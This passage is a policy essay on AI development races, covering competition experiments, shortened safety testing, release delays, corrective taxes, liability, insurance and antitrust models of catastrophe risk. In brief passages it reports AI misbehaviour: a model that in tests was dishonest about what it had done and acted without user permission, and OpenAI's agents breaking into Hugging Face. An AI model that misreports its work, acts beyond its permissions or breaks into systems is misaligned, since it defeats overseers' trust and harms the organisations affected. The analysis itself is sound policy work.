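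The prize was so large that even the smallest lead mattered. Over nine rounds, the average length of the game, two players who always played safe would finish with 59 tokens each. A player who made one unsafe move against such an opponent would win the whole prize. Even in the version where the risk of a setback could reach 90 percent, that single move would carry only a 10 percent risk, and the player could expect 99 tokens. But if both players always chose the unsafe move in that version, each could expect only about 7.

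From the second round on, players chose the unsafe move 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The level of risk may not explain this difference, because the researchers added the 10 percent version later and 69 percent of its players came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two versions. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk.

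For a player who had just played safe and was in an average position, the odds of an unsafe move were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Falling behind was more weakly linked to unsafe moves, and the link depended on the player's own last move. After a round in which both players had played safe, the odds of an unsafe move rose by 27 to 34 percent for each step a player was behind. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, those who were ahead were somewhat more likely to make another. A simpler analysis that ignored this difference found no general tendency for players who were behind to take more risks.

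The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of competition, because every player had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han note that in other laboratory studies, which varied the contest, people often took more risks when the winner received more of the reward or when they had little chance of winning. The participants in all these studies were individuals playing for small sums, whereas a company has lawyers, investors and a reputation, and many people take part in its decisions.

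### Shorter tests and a clause about rivals

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, but only days for the newer o3. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that the newspaper's sources attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one tester called the hurry "reckless".

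This is unusually direct evidence about a motive, since it comes from people close to the work. But they were anonymous and compared only a few models. A company can also need less time to test a model because it has automated its tests or learned from earlier ones. That probably wasn't the whole explanation, because the same people said the testing had become less thorough.

OpenAI has also stated in writing when it might lower its own standards in response to a competitor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a clause that allows OpenAI to reduce the safeguards it requires for a kind of danger if another developer releases a model with such dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information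 to support its claim that they are.

The clause permits behaviour much like that in the experiment, where players responded to an unsafe move with one of their own. Its conditions limit how much OpenAI can reduce its safeguards, but that limit depends on the other company's safeguards. If that company drops nearly all of them, OpenAI can drop most of its own and still be more protective. The clause only gives permission in advance, and is not evidence that OpenAI has ever used it.

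### Companies that waited

By the autumn of 2026, after the Hugging Face incident in July and several similar ones, some developers were delaying their models. On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare step for a major developer. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help, but in tests it was more often dishonest about what it had done, and it went ahead without asking users for permission.

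In the terms of Choi and colleagues' model, OpenAI had received bad news from the test. A firm that cared only about profit would also hold back the release at that point, so the decision doesn't prove that OpenAI put safety ahead of profit. It does show that testing could still stop a release in a very competitive market. Outside pressure may also have contributed. Beaumont (2026) notes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the announcement came a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump.

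On 30 November, without a failed test to prompt it, Anthropic delayed the start of its next training run by six weeks, from November to January, and held back the general release of some advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company might extend it in January.

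Amodei called a six-week delay significant given the fierce competition. In Gan's baseline, where three developers would otherwise finish together, arriving six weeks late would cut a developer's chance of winning the prize from 33 to 31 percent. That loss is real but not ruinous, though its size depends on the value that Gan assumed for a head start. Anthropic also had money to fall back on. Its stock market debut on 19 November raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, and the company had kept releasing new models in the preceding months.

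Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the new technology was. Outsiders, however, cannot tell whether a company is waiting out of caution or letting its rivals test the technology first.

Amodei thinks that competition can either weaken or strengthen safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, but also describes Anthropic's aim of getting companies to compete on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives hiring as an example. When recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he says, those companies become more interested in that practice. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also gives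 others a reason to hurry, because Anthropic is itself racing at the frontier. In his view, the company sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment and sometimes does not, and at other times events force its decision.

### What 272 experts expect

These cases conflict, but expert opinion gives some idea of how serious the problem is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks, each rating the severity of the risks they knew well.

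One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. It tied for the highest severity score, 3.49 out of 5, with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments did nothing new. Catastrophic harm meant either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so this is not an estimate of the chance of mass death.

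If companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the figure fell to about 7 percent, one of the largest drops in the study. Five other risks stayed above 10 percent. The experts may have thought races are easier to restrain than, for example, the spread of dangerous capabilities. But high estimates have more room to fall. The study also did not specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

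The same catastrophe could also fall under more than one heading. If a developer rushed out a model that somebody then used for a cyberattack, both the race and the attack would have contributed. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers. Perhaps they see a race as a cause of other dangers and name those instead. The study's estimates are averages of what experts believe, and it could not check them against past catastrophes.

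### Why the effect of competition is hard to measure

Fernández Domingos and Han describe direct evidence on competition and unsafe development as limited, and no study appears to have isolated the effect of competition at frontier developers. Researchers would need to know how a company would have tested the same model if its rivals had been weaker. Only a handful of these companies exist, and a strong new model puts pressure on all of them at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Competition has also intensified while models have become more capable and the public more alarmed, and a change in testing could be a response to any of the three.

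Public reports are a poor measure of how often companies delay releases or shorten tests. Companies announce their delays, whereas news of shortened tests tends to come from unnamed employees, and nobody outside the companies knows how many cases of either kind go unreported. Even the number of days spent on testing is hard to compare, because one company may test continuously during training and another mostly at the end.

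Researchers could learn more from cases where a rival unexpectedly announced a model while a company was halfway through its tests. They could check whether the company then finished testing sooner than planned or dropped some tests. To do this, they would need the original test schedules, which companies seldom publish. Amodei has proposed that the law place independent evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees, and these evaluators could keep the necessary records.

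## Making developers pay for harm: taxes, liability and insurance

In Choi and colleagues' model, a developer that causes a catastrophe may pay much less than the harm it does. A government can tax the developer in advance for the rest, or let victims sue for it afterwards. Neither changes the prize for winning the race, so in Gan's model developers would still race, though more slowly.

### A tax on haste

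A corrective tax charges a company for the harm its activity does to other people. Suppose a developer would earn an extra $30 million by releasing a model now instead of testing it for three more months. Releasing early adds a 1 percent chance of an accident that costs outsiders $5 billion, so the expected harm is $50 million. Without a tax, the developer releases early, even though the expected harm is greater than the gain. With a $50 million tax on skipping the tests, it finishes them first. A developer that stood to earn an extra $80 million would pay the tax and release early, which is the right choice if these are all the costs and benefits.

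If officials put the chance of an accident at 0.4 percent, they will set the tax at $20 million and the first developer will still release early. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a tax based on too low an estimate leaves part of the externality unpriced. This weakness is serious for dangers nobody has foreseen, because officials have hardly any basis for estimating them.

A tax also has to be based on something measurable. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) discusses taxes on data centres' electricity, carbon emissions, computing operations and tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies sell to users. These are fairly easy to count, but they are poor measures of danger. A tax on computing power would fall on safety research as well as capability research, and a token tax would be the same for a recipe as for equally long instructions on breaking into a bank. Such taxes could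 still help indirectly by paying for better regulators.

### When the developer is more optimistic than the regulator

A regulator can avoid estimating the risk by charging the developer only after an accident. In the example, the developer would owe $5 billion if the accident happened and nothing otherwise. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that this works perfectly when the developer and the public agree about the risk and the developer can pay. But a developer that puts the chance of an accident at 0.2 percent expects to pay only $10 million, so it releases early. The regulator could correct for this optimism by charging five times as much, but only if it knew what the developer believed.

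A tax charged in advance depends less on the developer's beliefs, because the developer pays the regulator's estimate of the harm whatever its own estimate is. But an optimistic developer still underrates the loss it would itself suffer in an accident. It also expects good news from a trial on a limited number of users, so it wants a larger trial than the regulator does. Guerreiro and colleagues derive a tax that corrects for both problems, but the formula includes the developer's beliefs. Developers that claim to be worried would pay less, so every developer has a reason to claim it. If all developers are charged the same rate per user, that rate can at best suit the average developer.

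They propose that the regulator control the number of users directly, in two stages:

1. The regulator compares the benefit to each user with the expected harm to everyone. If the benefit is larger, the developer may release the model to all. If not, it may only test the model on a limited group, in what regulators call a sandbox.
2. Everyone sees the test results. The regulator then either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model.

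The developer's private beliefs no longer matter, because an optimist simply fills whatever quota the regulator sets. The best size for the test is

μ = κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)),

up to a maximum of κ, the number of testers that is certain to reveal the harm. N is the number of people who might eventually use the model, and α describes how the chance of learning something grows with the test. Λ is the expected later gain per user, divided by the expected loss from each tester.

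Suppose that N is 100 million, κ is 10 million and α is one half, so that testing on 2.5 million people (a quarter of κ) gives an even chance of learning the truth. If the loss per tester is ten times the later gain per user, the regulator should allow 2.5 million testers. A developer that thinks the loss is five times the gain would want 10 million. A twofold disagreement about risk can therefore lead to a fourfold disagreement about how many people to expose.

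The proof assumes the regulator's beliefs are correct. If the developer is right and the regulator is too pessimistic, the rule keeps useful products off the market. The model also assumes that harm grows with the number of users, which fits fraud or political polarisation better than an AI agent that escapes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before the company had released the main model to anyone, so a rule about releases would not have covered the break-in.

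A tax can reproduce the two-stage rule if it confiscates the revenue of every developer that exceeds its quota, but such a tax is effectively a ban. Guerreiro and colleagues also accept that charging developers for harm afterwards works well when they know much more than officials, roughly agree with officials about the risk, and can pay for the harm. They associate this approach with the United States and the testing approach with the European Union. Companies sometimes run such tests voluntarily. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave a limited group access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before a wider release.

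*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models two competing technologies, either of which may prove harmful, and finds that liability often works better than restrictions in advance. A ban can stop a technology that would have turned out harmless, whereas liability lets companies weigh the possible harm against the benefits. But the model assumes that everyone starts with the same estimate of the risk, and developers and the public disagree a great deal about the risks of AI. Whether liability or testing works better therefore depends largely on how far apart their estimates are.

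### Waiting to learn and using AI to learn

Regulators who are unsure about a danger may prefer to wait for more evidence. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) calculate how slowly an economy should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster. In their example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using it by then cannot switch back. The harm in each sector is one to five times its output.

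Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the estimated risk. The 20 percent chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 such years and to about 3 percent after 40. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm, then add others as confidence grows. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

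In the model, a more capable technology should be adopted more slowly because it does more damage when it goes wrong, and because faster growth makes the loss from a short delay smaller relative to the gains still to come. When the possible damage is small compared with a sector's output, faster growth justifies faster adoption instead.

Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt AI too early, and a tax for each sector can correct this. If a disaster in a sector would do harm worth three times the sector's output and companies would bear a third of it, the model's formula gives a starting tax of 71 percent of output at the lower growth rate. The tax would fall to 30 percent after 20 years without a disaster. A uniform tax does worse because it delays adoption in every sector without changing which sectors adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social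 media, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. They suggest keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough, and find that combining such a ban with a uniform tax is better than either alone.

These results depend on learning about the danger simply by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers harms that show up only when people use the technology. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, does damage of 4 in each if it is harmful, and has a 30 percent chance of being harmful. A regulator who could learn nothing would refuse it, because it loses 0.2 per period on average. But if one period of full use reveals whether it is harmful, and the regulator can then withdraw it, adopting it at once is better, because the average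 gain of 0.7 in the second period exceeds the average loss of 0.2 in the first.

If nobody can withdraw AI once it is in use, early use reveals just as much about whether it is harmful, but the expected harm is greater. A regulator who thinks the chance of harm is 20 percent should then limit first-period use to two-thirds of the maximum, even though AI looks worthwhile on average. One who thinks the chance is 26 percent should allow about half the maximum, but should allow none if there is no chance to learn from early use. When laboratory research can find the harm, there is no reason to adopt AI early in order to learn, and the possibility of being unable to withdraw it favours waiting.

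Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the only way to address such risks is to "ship product and learn". That makes sense for errors that a company can correct after a few complaints, but a catastrophe would reveal that a model was dangerous too late for the lesson to be worth much. Gans mainly considers job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and sets aside the existential risks that some researchers associate with more general AI.

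### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence law, victims must show that a company failed to take reasonable care, whereas strict liability makes the company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, illustrates strict liability with a person hit by rubble from a neighbour's blasting and another bitten by a neighbour's pet tiger. American courts call such activities abnormally dangerous because they can do great harm even when done carefully, and Weil thinks frontier AI development belongs in the same category.

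The difference matters most for harms that nobody foresaw. Under negligence law, a court is unlikely to find a company careless for omitting a precaution that no one had thought of, so the company has little reason to look for unknown dangers. Even when a company was careless, victims may be unable to prove it because the company holds the evidence. Most victims can't expect a company to publish that evidence, but OpenAI publicly reported that it hadn't run its monitoring system on the tests, which would have given Hugging Face an unusually good case.

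Product liability only partly removes the need to prove negligence. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), American courts introduced strict product liability in the mid-twentieth century because negligence was so hard to prove, but have since moved back towards a negligence standard for faulty designs. A victim now has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, and perhaps nobody knows of one for a model with a trillion internal values.

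The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, published a model bill for American states in July. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm from their models. Claimants would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. The institute also objects to contracts through which developers pass liability on to smaller companies that use their models. Those companies cannot retrain a model, so making them pay gives the wrong companies the incentive to fix it.

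### How much should a developer pay?

The obvious answer is all of the harm, but Choi and colleagues reach a different one. A developer also keeps only part of the good that its product does, because customers usually value a product at more than its price. If it paid for all of the harm while earning only part of the benefit, it would be too cautious. For a single firm, they find that private and social incentives match when

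(harm − liability) / liability = consumer benefit / profit.

Suppose a catastrophe would cause harm of 100, of which the firm pays 20. If the technology is safe, the firm earns 5 and its customers gain 20 beyond what they pay. Both sides of the equation equal 4, so the firm bears one-fifth of the harm and receives one-fifth of the total benefit. Releasing the technology for a single period is worthwhile for both the firm and society if the chance of a catastrophe is below 20 percent. The firm's threshold would fall to 4.8 percent if it had to pay the full 100, and rise to 50 percent if it had to pay only 5.

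A court would find this rule hard to apply, because it would need to know how much customers benefit from a model. The condition also applies only when there is a single firm. With two firms, the advantage of being first can still lead a firm to release its model early, so Choi and colleagues would add measures to reduce that advantage and to make the firms' technologies less alike.

### Harms larger than the company

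Courts cannot make a company pay more than it has. If a developer with assets of $50 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of doing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $50 million, or 5 percent of it. If the catastrophe also destroyed the courts or killed the people who would have sued, the developer would pay nothing. Liability also works poorly for harms that spread small losses over millions of people, because none of them has much reason to sue.

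Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes collecting the unpaid amount earlier. If a developer's model causes a modest accident that reveals a risk of something far worse, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. In the example, the unpaid part of the expected harm is $950 million. If the same carelessness also has a 10 percent chance of causing a $10 million accident, the court would need to award $9.5 billion in punitive damages after that accident. The developer could pay this, and the prospect of paying it would make the developer account for the whole expected harm in advance.

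The court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen, and a small change in its estimate could move the award by billions of dollars. The award is also 950 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the proposal, acknowledges that current law greatly limits such damages.

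Companies might also respond by training their models to avoid only minor, visible failures. They would then escape punitive damages while the larger danger remained, and the public would lose the warning that small accidents provide. Weil recognises this problem and would allow the extra damages only where the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk. This seems the right test, though judges would have to settle questions on which safety researchers disagree. The proposal has no effect on dangers that aren't preceded by smaller accidents.

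Chen and Hua, in The Economic Journal, find in a theoretical analysis that when full liability for extreme losses is impractical, charging companies more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can benefit society, even if it reduces research. But if companies can do research aimed specifically at extreme risks, liability cannot produce the best outcome, and direct limits on those risks can work better.

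Frontier developers could also be made to pay jointly for catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible company could afford. The Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025) call this shared residual liability and model it on the state funds that pay policyholders when an American insurer fails. Lawfare's version of the proposal explains that this would give each company a financial reason to monitor the others. The company that caused the accident would still lose no more than it owned, so the plan depends on its rivals being able to see what it is doing and make it stop.

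### Insurance as a price on risk

A government can also require developers to buy insurance before they release a model. Victims could then collect more than the developer owns, and the developer would pay for the risk every year through its premium. An insurer that saw a 1-in-200 chance of a $10 billion claim would charge at least $50 million a year. If the developer reduced the chance to 1 in 1,000, it could save $40 million a year. Because the premium depends on the insurer's view of the risk, a developer's optimism would not lower it, whereas optimism can lead a developer to underestimate its future liability. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) outlines Weil's current framework, which combines strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

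Besides setting prices, insurers can help prevent the harm they cover. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, gives the example of car insurers, which have paid for safety training, monitored how customers drive and invested in research on better headlights. They did this because fewer crashes meant fewer claims.

AI insurers have very few catastrophes to learn from, whereas car insurers have records of millions of crashes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* adds that the losses could exceed the capital of any single insurer. Conventional insurance works best for frequent, limited and mostly unrelated accidents, but if thousands of businesses use the same AI model, one fault can produce thousands of claims on the same day. Catastrophe bonds might bring in more capital. Their buyers receive interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens, so the bonds'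 price would also reflect investors' view of the risk.

In 2025, major insurers sought to exclude AI from corporate liability policies, according to Guerreiro and colleagues. One of them, W. R. Berkley, drafted an exclusion for claims involving any actual or alleged use of AI. Other insurers, at Lloyd's of London, began that year to offer cover for businesses whose AI tools make costly mistakes, using products developed by the start-up Armilla. These products mostly concern the companies that use AI and the ordinary errors it makes, and do little to price a frontier developer's worst risks.

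Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect the insurance market to catch up with AI risks. Many existing policies already cover AI losses without mentioning them, and cyber insurance, which also started small, is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, is less optimistic. It points out that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers learned to price the risk without doing much to reduce it and never developed the means to verify how secure their customers were. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one for aviation, which would give insurers some of the records they lack.

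When private insurance falls short, a government can make an industry share some of the remaining costs, as the United States does with nuclear power. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has required American reactor operators to buy private insurance, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, all operators contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. This pooled contribution closely resembles shared residual liability. Operators owe nothing beyond it, and Congress decides what to do about any further costs.

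The cap, however, subsidises the risk of the worst accidents. Japan's government puts the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion, and an American operator would have no financial reason to avoid most of a loss that size. Nuclear regulators make up for this with licences and inspections. A similar cap for AI would need similar supervision, because developers would have no financial incentive to prevent harm beyond the cap.

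### Liability law in the United States and Europe

California has moved away from liability. In 2024, its governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that relied heavily on liability. The state's later law, SB 53, focuses on transparency. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, and a fine of $1 million is at most 0.1% of damage on that scale. Victims can still sue under ordinary law, but the institute argues that liability is of limited value against many of the most serious AI risks, partly because of problems with insurance.

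*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) reports that Colorado's 2026 law, which replaces the state's earlier AI Act, deals directly with how to divide fault. But juries may not follow such rules closely. Some states award nothing to a victim who is mostly to blame, and the paper cites research by Best and Donohue in which juries in those states were less likely to assign the victim more than half the fault. The damages a developer expects to pay therefore depend on jurors' sense of fairness as well as the statute.

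Bills in Congress would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025 to shield developers from many lawsuits over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make with AI, if the developers publish technical information about their models. Three months later, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability to AI. The RISE Act would encourage developers to disclose the weaknesses they know about, but would give them less reason to look for others.

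The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software and AI. Victims need not prove negligence, and a court can presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. A developer can avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed this defence. This defence leaves victims bearing much of the cost of unforeseeable harm. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

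### Does liability protect the public or the largest companies?

Critics say heavier liability would keep useful products off the market. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, which found that patents on medical implants fell by 35 percent after courts appeared likely to extend product liability. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) argues that many successful American technologies developed under limited liability, including COVID vaccines, SpaceX's launches, mobile phone towers and most software. Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if the extra cost of insurance exceeds the value of the added safety.

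The implant study shows that liability can discourage invention, but patent counts don't measure how many of the implants that were never developed would have injured people. Several of the protected technologies also had other safeguards. Regulators reviewed the COVID vaccines before anyone could use them, and American launch companies must buy insurance for damage to outsiders. Frontier AI models had no comparable approval process when the foundation wrote, so a liability waiver would have removed one of the few financial penalties for a mistake.

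The effect on competition is harder to judge. A rich company can afford lawyers and can pay damages that would ruin a start-up. But a start-up with few assets has less to lose from a catastrophe, so liability alone may restrain it too little. Compulsory insurance corrects this by making the start-up pay for its risk in advance, but that expense is also a barrier to entry. Lawmakers can limit that barrier by applying the requirement only to models with dangerous capabilities, as Weil suggests. A small company that builds an application on somebody else's model might gain, because strict liability for the frontier developer would make it harder for that developer to pass the cost of damages on to companies that use its model.

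Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the central problem, which is the externality. He rejects the view of Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung that liability should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. His argument is strong for accidents that a company can survive and a court can trace. For larger accidents, his proposal needs insurers or judges to price the danger beforehand, and they would have to rely on the kind of testing and reporting that regulation can require.

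## Competition law and the number of rivals

Competition law (antitrust law in the US), unlike taxes and liability, can change how many rivals an AI developer has and how much it gains by beating them. It does this by restricting mergers, cartels and the abuse of a dominant position. Its purpose is to protect customers, so any effect on AI risk is a by-product. That effect reduces risk in some economists' models and increases it in others.

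### Dividing the same resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. The firms expect an enormous reward for being first, but an unsafe AGI could cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe.

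If the industry's total resources stay the same but are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Part of the reason, as in Armstrong and colleagues' game, is that a firm's precautions matter only if it wins, and a firm with more rivals is less likely to win.

With enough firms, the risk becomes so high that AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that builds it, yet the firms keep racing. In an invented example, a safe AGI is worth 100 to its builder, a catastrophe is a loss of 200 for every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent whoever wins. Building AGI is then worth 60 − 80 = −20, so every firm would prefer that nobody built it. But each firm would still rather win than let a rival win, because a firm that stays out faces the same risk of catastrophe with no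 chance of the reward, which gives it an expected value of −80.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the number of firms at which this begins the critical market size. In the example, the industry reaches that size when the chance of catastrophe passes one in three. The result may explain why some executives warn of disaster and ask for regulation while investing billions in AI. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, notes that such requests need not be public-spirited, because a rule for the whole industry also relieves each firm of the pressure to keep up.

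*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model and calls the conditions that produce it the "suicide region". In that region, even the threat of extinction does not make firms hold back, although well-designed liability can. A firm has little reason to hold back if someone else would then get AGI instead. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do hold back when the danger is great, perhaps because they can watch each other and change speed at any time.

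### Limits on chips, mergers and promises

A government that wants to slow AI development might restrict computing power. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, this always delays AGI, but it makes AGI safer only when there are more firms than the critical number. Below that number, firms with more resources spend enough of them on safety to reduce the risk, so a restriction would make AGI arrive later but be more dangerous. A regulator would therefore need to know whether the industry is above or below the critical number, which depends partly on what firms privately expect to gain from AGI.

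Mergers reduce the number of firms and can make the race safer. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities. Competition authorities usually try to do nearly the opposite.

A firm can also help by promising to slow down. If its rivals believe the promise, they slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. According to UChicago Harris, a cautious public project could have a similar effect on private developers.

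### From two developers to five

The table shows the hurdle in Gan's model for different numbers of developers, with the prize kept at three times the stake, as in the baseline. The hurdle is again the cut in hazard that a developer requires to accept another month of delay.

| Developers | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share (%) | Takeoff period (months) | Catastrophe probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
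| 2 | 5.0 | 11 | 28 | 53 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95 | 15 | 81 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 95 | 15 | 81 |

The row for three developers is Gan's assumed baseline, and the other rows follow from it. The results for four and five developers are the same because both cases reach the model's 95 percent ceiling on research.

Each new rival raises the hurdle. Each developer then causes a smaller share of the industry's total hazard, so it ignores more of the damage from its own rushing, and it has one more competitor to take the prize from. With a single developer, the formula gives the same hurdle as a common rule on speed, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 6 percent.

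These figures assume that five developers working at a given pace are together no more dangerous than two, which is hard to believe if each trains its own models and can make its own mistakes. Gan also tries a version in which every developer adds a fixed amount of hazard. The hurdle is then 7.5 percent for two developers, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five, so beyond three, an extra rival makes each developer slightly less hasty. This is because more developers compete for the same prize, and each one's expected winnings become small compared with the stake it wants to protect. But total risk still rises with every developer from one to five, because more developers can make mistakes.

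A merger would probably reduce risk by less than the table suggests, because Gan removes a developer along with its chips, whereas a merger combines both developers' chips. If two equal developers merged, the new company would have twice the computing power of either, a level each would otherwise have reached six months later. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the industry keeps all its resources when firms combine, so their result applies more directly to mergers.

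### A larger prize for the company that wins

But having fewer rivals can also increase the prize for winning, because a company that dominates its market can charge more and keep its customers longer. The prospect of a larger prize gives every company a stronger reason to hurry. The next table applies Gan's formula to prizes of three sizes.

| Developers | Hurdle if the prize equals the stake (%) | If it is 3 times the stake (%) | If it is 9 times the stake (%) |
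|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.3 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 10.6 | 16.6 |

If a merger reduced four developers to three but tripled a prize that had been equal to the stake, the hurdle would rise from 5.5 to 8.3 percent and the race would speed up. But a merger from three developers to two would lower the hurdle from 8.3 to 6.6 percent and slow the race, even if the prize grew from three to nine times the stake. The outcome depends on how much market power the merger creates, which competition authorities already know how to study.

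In the table, three developers competing for the smallest prize have a lower hurdle than two competing for either of the larger ones. Competition authorities could therefore slow the race without reducing the number of developers, by limiting what a dominant company can earn from its position. This seems a better use of competition law than letting rivals merge.

Choi and colleagues suggest that governments reduce the advantage of being first by supporting open models, which give customers a cheaper alternative. Korinek and Vipra, two economists they cite, think that a leading developer could keep extending its lead by using its own AI in research. If so, the reward for being first may grow while developers compete, and an authority that waits until one company dominates will act too late to remove the incentive.

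### Concentration as a risk of its own

Gan's 6 percent for a lone developer covers only accidents and loss of control during the takeoff period, and having one developer would create other problems. The online essay *Should there be just one western AGI project* compares a single project with several. A single project would remove the race among western developers, but it would concentrate power in one organisation with close ties to the US government and give the rest of the world less access to advanced AI. It might also lead China to speed up, in which case the number of western rivals would matter less. The effect on security is unclear, since one project could spend more on protecting its models but might attract larger attacks.

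Choi and colleagues point out that having only a few developers also makes it more likely that one fault disrupts many banks and hospitals at once. Extra companies reduce this danger only if their models fail in different ways, and a tenth chatbot company that uses the same methods as the others might add very little variety. Choi and colleagues would therefore give academic researchers more computing power and data to try other approaches.

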